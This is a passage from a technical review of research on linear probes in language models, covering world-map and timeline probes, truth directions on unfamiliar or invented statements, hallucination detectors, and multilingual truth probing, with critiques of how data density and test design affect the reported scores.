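|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,406 | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 9,953 | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
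| Asia | 7,104 | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 9,614 | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 3,526 | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |

With a random split of the same places, Llama 2's median errors are about 3 degrees for latitude and 8 for longitude. When continents are held out, its R² over all the predictions is −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. GloVe's R² is lower, at −0.52 and −0.89.

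Llama 2's longitude error is largest in the Americas, which have an enormous amount of English text about them, and smallest in Africa, so the failures don't follow data density. Position on the map explains them better. When the Americas are held out, the probe's training set contains hardly any places far west of Greenwich, and the probe has to extrapolate across a third of the globe. When Africa is held out, the training set still includes places to its north and east.

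A failure to extrapolate also doesn't prove that the model lacks a map. If its activations contain waves like those in Karkada and colleagues' theory, then weights that turn the waves into longitude over Europe, Africa and Asia may give badly wrong values elsewhere, because waves rise and fall while longitude keeps changing in one direction. The test does rule out the simple claim that longitude lies along one straight direction, which a probe can learn on some continents and use on the others.

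For the historical figures, Barenholtz left out five blocks of roughly 7,000 people each. R² over all the predictions was 0.19 for Llama 2, 0.11 for Pythia and below zero for the static embeddings. The overall score hides how much Llama 2's error varied between blocks. In the three middle blocks, which cover deaths from 1151 to 1814, its median error was between 97 and 133 years, close to the 101 years it had under a random split. The median error was 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 years for those who died after 1814.

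The last of these periods is the best documented, so a shortage of text can't explain its large error. The probe had to extrapolate at both ends of the timeline but could interpolate in the middle, as it could when Gurnee and Tegmark left out single centuries.

### Places without an entity vector

Barenholtz's closest comparison by data density is between items with and without an entity vector in Wikipedia2Vec, a split made for another purpose. Wikipedia2Vec is a static embedding that gives Wikipedia articles their own vectors, called entity vectors, separate from those of the words in their titles. A town called Fully can therefore have a different vector from the adverb. In the April 2018 release that Barenholtz used, 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures had an entity vector. The table gives R² for both groups, using the same probes.

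| | Places with (latitude / longitude) | Places without | Figures with | Figures without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Real data show the same pattern as the opening example. The 695 places without a vector are a tenth of the test set. Llama 2's R² is almost 0.2 lower on them, but including them lowers the pooled R² by only 0.01 or 0.02, to 0.88.

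Whether a place has an entity vector is a poor proxy for data density. A place may lack one because little has been written about it, but also because its article's title has changed since 2018 or because the dataset's version of the name doesn't match. None of the 695 places is truly obscure, since each passed Gurnee and Tegmark's page-view filter. GloVe also does worse on the same places by a similar amount, although it represents a place only through the words in its name. This suggests that their names are less informative, which would hurt any method.

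R² also depends on how widely the true values are spread. Death years have a standard deviation of 482 years among figures with a vector and 396 among those without, so the same error in years lowers R² more in the second group. Llama 2's R² falls from 0.82 in the first group to 0.68 in the second, but its typical error grows by only a tenth, from 204 years (482 × √0.18) to 224 years (396 × √0.32). Barenholtz doesn't give the spreads for places, so the same check isn't possible there.

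The entity vectors are also a stronger baseline than averaged word vectors, because they already distinguish between places that share a name. On the places that have an entity vector, they reach an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates, about the same as Pythia's 0.77 and 0.81. The R² values alone make the entity vectors and Pythia look equally precise, but the median error on these places is 2,448 kilometres for the entity vectors, 1,192 for Pythia and 758 for Llama 2. R² is based on squared errors, which give the most weight to the largest misses, so Pythia has probably put a minority of places on the wrong continent, perhaps by confusing their names, and done much better on the rest.

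The entity vectors score 0.80 on year of death, statistically indistinguishable from Llama 2's 0.82. The comparison somewhat favours the entity vectors, because each one is already matched to the right person and because they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets.

### Information the pooled probe missed

One of Barenholtz's results, however, suggests that the ordinary probe understates what the models contain. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from an item's country, which is roughly equivalent to subtracting each country's average activation. This removed a fifth to a quarter of their variance. A new probe trained on the remainder had an R² of at most 0.01, as one would expect with country identity gone, but it ordered places within countries far better than the original probe. For Llama 2, the within-country correlation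 rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. For Pythia, it rose from 0.20 to 0.47 for latitude and from 0.12 to 0.49 for longitude.

An R² of 0.01 is consistent with a correlation of 0.55. Within-country variance is 4% of the total, and a correlation of 0.55 accounts for 0.55², or 30%, of it, which adds about 0.012 to the pooled R². Ridge regression minimises total squared error, and using this information is unlikely to reduce that error if it makes the regression even slightly worse at distinguishing countries.

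A feature that helps a probe tell countries apart can make its predictions within a country worse. Suppose one direction in the activations reflects how much a place has to do with snow. A probe can use it to separate Norway from Spain, which reduces its total error considerably. But the same weight also makes the probe place the ski resort in Spain's Sierra Nevada north of Madrid, although it is near the southern coast. Within Spain, the snow direction adds noise that can obscure a weaker but more accurate signal of latitude. Subtracting the country averages removes the reason to use snow, so a new probe can rely on the weaker signal instead.

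The result is also some evidence for a shared map. The new probe has one set of weights for the whole world, so whatever distinguishes north from south in one country must do so, at least partly, in others. Separate yes-or-no features for each country wouldn't produce this, but features for states and provinces might, and many of the names in the dataset include a state or province. Barenholtz then removed whatever the static embeddings could predict beyond country membership, which should remove part of what such words contribute. The correlations for Llama 2 fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52, so word associations account for some of the ordering within countries, but apparently not most of it.

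Removing century identity revealed no similar hidden information about dates. Llama 2's correlation within centuries was 0.12 before the removal and 0.13 after it, and fell to 0.03 once the static structure was also removed.

Barenholtz pooled all the test places into a single correlation, so neither 0.35 nor 0.55 applies to any particular country. The 6,690 places are spread over 273 countries and territories, an average of about 25 each, and countries with many listed places and long distances between those places dominate the result. The correlation could be 0.6 in the United States and zero in Burkina Faso, and the pooled figure would not show the difference. Like R², the within-group correlation can therefore hide poor results in a sparse group. Calculating a separate correlation for each country would require many more places from the smaller countries than this dataset has.

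### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz ran similar comparisons on two other claims from 2026, and in one of them the average score hid a weakness in the static vectors. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported a direction for pain in 25 open models. On one of their sets of sentences, averaged static vectors separated pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the best keyword classifier and 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. When the controls were descriptions of intense positive experiences, the static vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71, while every language model separated the two. Most of the controls were evidently easier than these, so the overall score understated the gap between the static vectors and the language models on the harder ones.

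The second claim concerned directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, found using stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion. The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used replacements. Static vectors assigned these to the correct one of 12 emotions 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Stories that avoid the word "desperate" can still mention the debts, arrests and divorces that people write about when they use it.

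### Larger models and other floors

The largest model Barenholtz tested has 7 billion parameters, a tenth the size of Gurnee and Tegmark's largest. Larger models may well have finer maps or extrapolate better to a missing continent. The paper also contains no interventions, so it can't show whether the models use the information the probes decode. The floor is probably too low, because averaging the word vectors in a name discards their order. Barenholtz claims only that high decoding accuracy on new items is not enough to show that language models have a map, not that they lack one.

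No direct reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest is the work of Garg, who does not cite Barenholtz. Garg asks how much of the distance between the spelling floor, 0.61 for places, and a perfect score the probe covers. For the largest Llama 2 model and the world dataset that is

(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77

and for the 7-billion-parameter model it is 0.70. On historical figures, where the spelling floor is 0.60, the shares are lower, at 0.58 and 0.46.

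Garg rightly reads the result for places as good evidence of information beyond the names, but it doesn't answer Barenholtz's question. Giving a predictor the correct country for every place would raise its score from 0.61 to 0.96, without any information about where in the country each place lies. A model could therefore achieve most of the improvement Garg reports just by sorting places by country.

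Newer models show a similar drop in accuracy when they answer questions about more specific locations. *GPSBench* (2026) tests whether models can match GPS coordinates with places. The models it covers got the country right 59% to 97% of the time, the province or state 26% to 73%, and the exact city 1% to 23%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the country right in 96.8% of cases and the city in 23.0%, compared with 59.4% and 1.0% for Qwen3 8B.

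Naming the exact city is a harsh standard, since a model gets no credit for naming a town a few kilometres away. Provinces are a fairer comparison, and accuracy for them is already much lower than for countries. The better models are also more accurate at every level, which is a reason to doubt that the within-country figures for Llama 2 7B would hold for a current model.

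## Truth probes on unfamiliar statements

A truth probe takes the activation for a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and predicts whether the statement is true. A low score on a statement about a rarely mentioned subject can mean that the model never learned the fact, or that the probe's direction works only on other kinds of statements.

### Finding a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used lists of short statements built from fixed templates. One list is about which countries cities are in, another is about what Spanish words mean, and a third compares pairs of numbers. Each list includes both true and false statements, such as one that puts a city in the wrong country. They ran the statements through Llama 2 and saved the activation on the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole claim.

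Their simplest probe uses the difference between two averages:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Here μ(true) is the mean activation of the true statements and μ(false) is that of the false statements. The probe scores a new activation h by the weighted sum θ · h. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, can tilt its direction to avoid interference from another feature that varies in the data, such as the topic. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate, but shifting activations along the difference of means had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true.

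A probe fitted to one list of statements might detect something peculiar to that list, so they tested each probe on the other lists. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the direction was the same for both. One of the two researchers later reported, in a comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise*, that transfer between lists improved with size across the Llama 2 models.

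Marks and Tegmark used only facts that the models had very likely learned, because they wanted to study how models represent truth without also testing factual recall. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how models represent the truth of obscure facts.

Theory gives some reason to expect truth probes to have trouble with unfamiliar statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer model that develops a truth direction. Each training sequence contains two subjects, each paired with an attribute, and the attributes are either both correct or both random. A model that detects an error in the first pair can therefore predict the second attribute better. Real text has a weak version of this pattern. In a set of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about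 twice as often as they would be if errors were independent.

The toy model memorised the subject-attribute pairs first and learned to separate true from false later. It compares the attribute in the text with the one it has stored for the subject, and the two cancel when they match. It can't make this comparison for a subject with no stored attribute. "True" in this model means only that the attribute is the one that usually accompanies the subject in training.

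### Facts the model may not know

Researchers label statements true or false by checking the facts. They can use an atlas to confirm that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for judging the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) use this example in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* to argue that such labels are a poor proxy for what a model has learned.

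The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts in a balanced test, the probe is right on a share a of those, and it guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

k · a + (1 − k) · ½

With a = 0.98, accuracy is 0.96 for a group in which the model has stored 95% of the facts and 0.64 for one in which it has stored 30%, even though the direction is equally good in both. But an accuracy of 0.64 could also come from a model that has stored every fact and a direction that separates true statements from false ones badly. Asking the model questions about the same facts gives an estimate of k, though probably a low one, because models often fail to recall rare facts they have stored.

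Unknown facts are less harmful in the probe's training set. If their true and false versions have the same average activation, they only shorten the difference of means from δ to kδ. The direction stays the same, although noise matters more when there are few examples.

The formula assumes that the probe performs at chance when the model hasn't learned the fact, but names often contain clues. A model trained on no text about Székesfehérvár could still recognise the spelling as Hungarian. A fair test of rare places would pair each name with wrong countries that its spelling doesn't rule out.

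A probe can also score low because of the task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the difficulty of statements that all relied on knowing which country a city is in. They tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements transferred well to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on a two-city version of this task reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the information was at least partly readable, but along a different direction.

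The prompt also changed the truth direction. With "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. If the task or wording also differs between common and rare subjects, we can't attribute the gap between them to data density.

### Truth or familiarity

A truth probe may partly detect how familiar a statement is. A city appears in text with its own country much more often than with a randomly chosen one, so a probe could score well by detecting that association. Marks and Tegmark mention that a model might represent "close association", as between Beijing and China, instead of truth. Models also seem to represent whether they know a name. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found directions for this and showed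 that they influence whether a model answers or declines.

Negated statements can test whether a probe detects truth or only association between terms. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "Paris" and "France" are closely associated. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A probe that detected only association would produce the same ranking. In the middle layers, the probes transferred well, so they were detecting more than association there.

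Testing a probe on negated statements also helps to rule out that it only detects probable text. Truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to affirmative city statements, but at −0.63 for negated ones, so a probe that works on both can't be relying on probability alone.

These tests use well-known facts, and a model might judge them by recalling an association and reversing it when it reads "not". That would be a reasonable method, but it would fail on falsehoods that people often repeat and truths they seldom write down. The table shows the expected scores for a probe that detects only truth and for one that detects only familiarity.

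| Statement | Truth | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | High | High |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | Low | High |
| Reggane is in Algeria, if the model knows this | High | Low |
| Reggane is in Algeria, if the model doesn't | No consistent score | Low |

The second and third rows distinguish the two. The third row requires evidence from outside the probe that the model knows the fact, such as correct answers to several wordings of the question.

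### True, false and neither

A two-way probe has no category for a statement that the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added one, using statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," to stand in for facts a model can't have learned. They made similar lists for medicines and word definitions, all in English, and tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

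The method trains three linear probes, one each for true, false and neither, and converts their scores into probabilities. It includes every token in the statement because the full stop may not carry the signal. During training, only tokens that complete the claim, such as the country's name, can count as evidence for a label.

Older two-way probes were also tested with a rule that labeled a statement "neither" unless exactly one of the two labels was plausible. Even with this rule, they often classified invented statements as true or false with confidence. The three-way probe did better and transferred better to other topics. Its directions for true and false were far from exact opposites, so a statement could score low for truth without scoring high for falsehood.

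Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed activations along the new probe's truth direction, which made the correct answer more likely relative to a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the difference of means. An older two-way method that also models negation reached 0.41 even though it transferred poorly, so a direction can influence answers without being a general truth direction.

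The invented statements are an imperfect substitute for statements about sparsely documented places. Both the town and the country in them are made up, so a probe could recognise "neither" from the unknown country alone, whereas a statement about a small town in Burkina Faso pairs an unfamiliar name with a familiar one. The training labels for real places are also based on facts about the world, whether or not the model knows them, so the probe learns to call a correct statement true even when the model has never encountered the town. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest using facts that emerged after a model's training data ends.

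The method also uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible labels that is guaranteed to include the right one for, say, 90% of statements. This guarantee is an average over all statements, so the sets can still often miss the right label for statements about rare subjects.

### Relabelling fictional and invented statements

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares statements containing names from fiction, which a model has probably read about, with statements containing made-up names that refer to nothing. An example of the first is "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which names the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. An example of the second is "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The version revised in 2026 covers 21 open models with 3 to 72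 billion parameters. The paper uses the same three subjects as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad.

Dies and colleagues tested in two ways what happens to ordinary true statements when a group of fictional or invented ones counts as true.

In the first, they put 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt, then asked whether a real statement was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction when a model called a true statement true without the added text but not with it. For cities, the median retraction rate across models was 51% when the invented names imitated the spelling of real ones and 53% when they imitated fictional ones. It was 27% with fictional statements, and 17% when these were all correct within their stories. For word definitions, the corresponding rates were 49% and 67% with invented statements, and 34% and 29% with fictional ones.

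In the second, they did not change the model but retrained the three-way probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, with the chosen group labelled as true. They then counted retractions, which are real true statements that the old probe had classed as true and the new one did not. Median retraction rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. The table shows retractions pooled over all 21 models, as a percentage of the true statements tested. Its last column shows the result of adding random vectors with statistics similar to those of real activations.

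| Subject | Invented, like real names | Invented, like fictional names | Fictional | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Medicines | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Word definitions | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

For cities, fictional statements caused more retractions than invented ones, the reverse of the order in the prompting experiment. For medicines, invented statements caused more retractions than fictional ones, but only slightly more than random vectors, which can't be familiar or unfamiliar in any useful sense.

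The two experiments measure different things, because a prompt full of nonsense changes every later activation, while retraining a probe changes none. Given such a prompt, a model may reasonably treat the questions as being about an imaginary world, or treat "neither" as the expected answer. In retraining, the real true statements keep their labels, and if the invented statements form a separate cluster, a probe with thousands of weights can usually move them to the "true" side without changing how it classifies the real ones. A low retraction rate therefore shows mainly that the invented statements are easy to separate from real ones.

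Dies and colleagues describe the two sets of results as qualitatively aligned and conclude that unfamiliar content makes models' beliefs less stable. The first experiment is good evidence that unfamiliar text in a prompt makes a model's answers less stable, but the second gives little evidence that it makes the model's representation of truth less stable. Whether either experiment measures belief is a separate philosophical question.

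The choice of probe also changes the result. With the difference of means, invented cities caused retractions for 7.1% and 6.5% of the true statements, fictional ones for 4.8% and random vectors for 32%. Dies and colleagues attribute this instability to the probe, because everything labelled true shifts μ(true) towards itself. This means the size of the group also matters. The two invented groups contained 1,752 and 960 city statements and the fictional group 700, which could by itself explain the order of their retraction rates. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, because its prompts always contained 100 statements.

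Familiarity is also hard to measure without the training data. Dies and colleagues estimated it with the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of the names or terms in each statement. For statements about cities, Llama 3 8B's average was 0.23 for true statements, 0.22 for false ones, 0.16 for fictional ones and 0.02 for invented ones. Because the averages for true and false statements are so close, the measure reflects familiarity with the names much more than with the fact that connects them.

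Neither experiment compares true statements about common subjects with true statements about rare ones. The closest evidence is an exploratory analysis of the statements that models retracted. Rare or obscure concepts were a theme in these statements for 15 of the 21 models. However, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, proposed the themes, and its instructions listed rarity and familiarity among the patterns to look for. Counting how often the subjects of retracted and stable statements appear in an open corpus would provide stronger evidence.

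### Stability among related statements

In September 2026, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, replaced the relabelling with a measure for single statements. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make the first claim more fragile. For a statement P that the probe classes as true, they define stability as

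γ(P) = share of other statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

Here x ranges over every other statement in the domain that the probe doesn't class as false. Probing the model's activations for the sentence "Given x, P" gives an estimate of Pr(P | x). The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classes as true.

Across 12 models, the median stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word definitions. This ranking can't isolate the effect of data density, because the subjects also differ in other ways. For example, it is clear which country a city is in, while people can disagree about whether two words are synonyms.

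Differences between individual statements may be more useful. The same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, with median correlations of 0.23 to 0.31. This held even after allowing for how strongly each model supported a statement on its own. Shared gaps in training text could produce this pattern, but so could ambiguous wording, and the paper doesn't measure how often the statements' subjects appear in training text.

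The researchers also checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They matched statements with similar probe probabilities, asked the model about each and challenged its answer three times. The model's confidence changed more on the less stable statements in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The uncertainty range included zero in 24 of the 36, so the pattern is suggestive but most individual results are weak.

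### Invented names in long answers

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag names, dates and citations that a model makes up while writing a long answer. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each item and label it as supported or not, then trained a probe to predict the label from the activations on the item's tokens.

For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Small trainable additions to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, this version caught 72% of unsupported ones.

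The labels may be biased against groups with sparse data, because Obeso and colleagues counted an item as made up if the search found too little information to decide. A real village with almost no presence on the web could therefore receive the same label as an invented one, and a probe trained on such labels would learn to treat obscurity as a sign of error. In a check on Wikipedia passages with planted mistakes, the labelling system found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The paper doesn't break down these figures, or the probe's 10% false-alarm rate, by how well known the items were, so false alarms could be much more common for rare names.

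The probes did worse on text from another model when that model was larger than the one being probed, which fits the familiarity reading. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may lack the knowledge to recognise the larger one's correct statements. However, the linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B also separated correct from incorrect solutions to mathematical problems with an AUROC of 0.86, although these contain no names to recognise. This is evidence that familiarity is not the whole explanation. The probe may be detecting the model's uncertainty more generally, which would rise for rare facts as well as for hard problems.

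### Evidence against a link with frequency

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (November 2026), Born, Kambhatla and colleagues found almost no increase in errors as subjects became rarer, though errors should increase if models make things up because a subject is rare. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for each phrase's code in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models returned did not exist in the current American edition.

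Rarer concepts had a slightly higher share of non-existent codes, but the correlation with frequency was −0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance. More specific concepts also had slightly more errors (a correlation of 0.09), which Born and colleagues attribute to their appearing less in the training text.

The result is a reason not to assume that rarity explains every error, but it's weak evidence about pretraining. Born and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a competing tool, counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries. A term can be common in hospital notes but seldom appear on the web next to its code. The phrases that most often led to non-existent codes were routine blood test abbreviations, such as MCV and RDW. Presumably, the models can define these abbreviations but fail to reproduce a long string of digits.

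The correlation also leaves out most of the mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code for 45% of the phrases and a non-existent one for 14%, so the other 41% got real but incorrect codes. Rare concepts could account for a larger share of those errors without affecting the correlation. Because the study scores only the models' answers, it can't show whether a probe would have found the right concept in their activations.

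## Truth probes across languages

The truth probes in the previous section were applied to English statements. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model also separates true from false in Tamil. She can train a probe on Tamil statements and test it on new ones, which shows whether a weighted sum of the model's activations can separate true Tamil statements from false ones. Training the probe on English statements and testing it on Tamil ones instead shows whether the two languages share a direction for truth. An English probe can fail on Tamil even where a Tamil probe would work, so poor transfer is not evidence that the model lacks the information in Tamil.

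### Sixteen languages in 2024

Li, Zhao and colleagues trained separate probes for 16 languages in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (September 2024). They took the 1,496 English statements about cities that Marks and Tegmark had released, such as "The city of Lyon is in France", and used Google Translate to translate them into 15 other languages. For each language, they trained a logistic regression on the last-token activations from 80% of the statements and tested it on the other 20%. They used Google's Gemma, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, with 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion, all of which are far weaker than today's models.

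The table shows the share of test statements that the probe classified correctly in the final layer of the two largest models. It omits German, French, Spanish and Indonesian, for which the probe scored between 0.97 and 0.99 in both models.

| Language | Script | Gemma 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.76 | 0.88 |
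| Turkmen | Latin | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Kazakh | Cyrillic | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hawaiian | Latin | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Telugu | Telugu | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Oriya | Oriya | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Burmese | Burmese | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Kannada | Kannada | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Li and colleagues classed the last nine languages as low-resource and concluded that probes are consistently more accurate in high-resource ones. Chinese fits this conclusion poorly. It has an enormous amount of digital text, but its scores across the five models were only 0.69 to 0.88. In Gemma 7B it scored no higher than Hindi or Turkmen and lower than Burmese.

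The scores also depend heavily on the model. The score for Burmese was 0.81 in Gemma 7B but 0.44 in Qwen 7B, and Gemma 7B scored higher than Gemma 2B in all nine low-resource languages. A low score in one of these models is therefore weak evidence of how a newer or larger model would score.

### How a two-way probe can score below 0.5

Guessing would be right half the time, but 22 of the 45 scores for low-resource languages are below 0.5. With about 299 test statements, a guessing probe would usually score between 0.44 and 0.56. Tamil's 0.39 in Qwen 7B is well below that range, as is the lowest score, 0.33 for Burmese in Qwen 0.5B.

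A likely cause is the pairing of statements. In the released data, each city appears once with its own country and once with another, as Xingtai does with China and Russia. Suppose a probe detects which city a statement mentions but not whether the country fits. If its training set contains "The city of Xingtai is in China", labelled true, it learns to label statements about Xingtai true. It then wrongly labels "The city of Xingtai is in Russia" true in the test set.

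If an 80/20 split ignores the pairs, about 80% of test statements have their partner in the training set, and a probe that reads only the city gets all of these wrong. For the other 20%, both statements about the city are in the test set. The probe gives both the same answer and gets one of them right. Its expected accuracy is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.10

A probe needs to rely on the city only some of the time to fall below chance. If it did so for 27.5% of the test statements and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be

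0.275 × 0.10 + 0.725 × 0.50 = 0.39

which is Tamil's score in Qwen 7B. The probes could easily have learned individual cities, because they had between 1,024 and 4,096 weights to fit about 1,200 training statements.

Li and colleagues give the 80/20 ratio but don't mention keeping pairs together, so this explanation fits the numbers but isn't certain. Rerunning the experiment with both statements about each city on the same side of the split would test it. A probe that could read only the city would then score exactly 0.5.

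If the explanation is right, the Tamil activations identify the city well enough to make the probe consistently wrong, so a score of 0.39 doesn't mean they are noise. A score near 0.5, like Oriya's 0.54 in Gemma 7B, could also combine a real but weak truth signal with errors from split pairs. In English, the truth signal is apparently strong enough to outweigh the city, so the split does little harm, and the table probably exaggerates the gap between languages.

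Comparing the probe with a simpler predictor wouldn't correct for this, because a predictor that used only the words of the statement would make the same mistake. Garg rescales a probe's score against the score of such a predictor, but not when the predictor scores well below chance.

### Script and translation

In Qwen 7B, scores for the low-resource languages differed by script. Turkmen, Kazakh and Hawaiian, which use the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, scored between 0.65 and 0.67, while the six languages with Indian or Burmese scripts scored between 0.39 and 0.50. Hindi is one of those six, although it has far more digital text than Hawaiian or Turkmen.

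The alphabet could matter in more than one way. A translator can leave "Lyon" unchanged in a Turkmen sentence, so the model may recognise the name from English text. In Tamil, the name must be respelled in a different script, and the tokeniser may split it into many small pieces. Grammar also differs between the two groups. Eight of the nine low-resource languages normally put the verb last, while none of the seven high-resource ones does so in simple statements. Sixteen languages are too few to separate these influences from the amount of pretraining text.

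Machine translation also changed the meaning of the instruction between languages. Before each statement, Li and colleagues put an instruction to judge whether it was "Positive or Negative", which suggests its tone more than its truth. Google Translate's Tamil version is roughly a question about whether a testimony is honest or negative, and its Hawaiian version is an instruction to argue about whether the statement is good or not good. Poulis and colleagues found that the wording before a statement can change the truth direction, so the probes in different languages may not have measured the same property.

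Errors in the statements themselves probably matter less. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), the researchers checked 600 questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini had translated into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They judged about 90% of the translations correct, and most errors were variant spellings of names. Some other translation systems they tried made worse mistakes, such as translating the company name Future Shop into Hindi as "shop of the future".

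If translation made 10% of the statements meaningless, a probe that guessed on those and was right on 99% of the rest would still score 0.94. Translation would have to ruin almost half of the statements to lower the score to 0.76, which is what Gemma 7B scored in both Hindi and Chinese. Ordinary translation errors therefore don't fully explain the low scores, unless Google Translate did much worse on city names than GPT-4o-mini did.

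Later work uses different checks. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which tests detectors in French, Bangla and Amharic, translates French and Amharic items back into English and finds that 96% keep their meaning. Back-translation could miss a misspelled name, because the translation system may correct the spelling. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) builds 1,500 true and false claims from fixed templates in each language. Each true claim differs from its false counterpart in only one term, which has the same position in every language. The paper also compares a linear probe with the model's verdict on each claim, so it can distinguish languages in which the probe cannot read the information from those in which the model fails to use it.

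### Detectors trained in the language they are used in

Datta and colleagues got a more favourable result for low-resource languages, but on a different task. They asked four Mistral and Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, factual and academic questions in up to five languages. For example, Llama 70B correctly named the county seat of Irion County, Texas, in English and German but gave the wrong town in Hindi and Bengali. They then trained a small classifier with one hidden layer to predict from the models' internal states whether each answer was right.

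The models answered far fewer questions correctly in low-resource languages than in English. The detectors also lost accuracy, but their drop was often several times smaller, and in some cases they did better than in English. Datta and colleagues suggest that models may encode their own uncertainty even in languages where they know little.

This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because the labels mean different things. If a model has never learned where a city is, a probe for the truth of a statement about it can do no better than chance, but a detector of wrong answers can still succeed because the model is likely to answer wrongly. Detecting wrong answers may also be easier in Bengali. If the model answers correctly only about famous places, recognising a famous name is enough to predict which answers are right.

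Probes for grammar and topic show that text in a related language can partly make up for missing text. Aduah and Meyer trained probes to find the names of people, places and organisations in Luganda. The probes did better on models adapted to related African languages, but not to Luganda, than on AfroLM, which was trained on Luganda. When the task was classifying news articles by topic, however, some layers of the models gave lower scores in Luganda than an untrained network. Aduah and Meyer couldn't explain this, but mention scarce data as one possible cause.

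### Moving an English probe to another language

The most informative transfer results come from *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Xiao and colleagues used questions that rest on either a true assumption ("When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?") or a false one ("When did Google release ChatGPT?"). GPT-4o translated the questions from English into seven Asian languages, and linguists checked the translations. The researchers trained a linear probe for each language and layer to tell the two types of question apart, and tested each probe on all eight languages.

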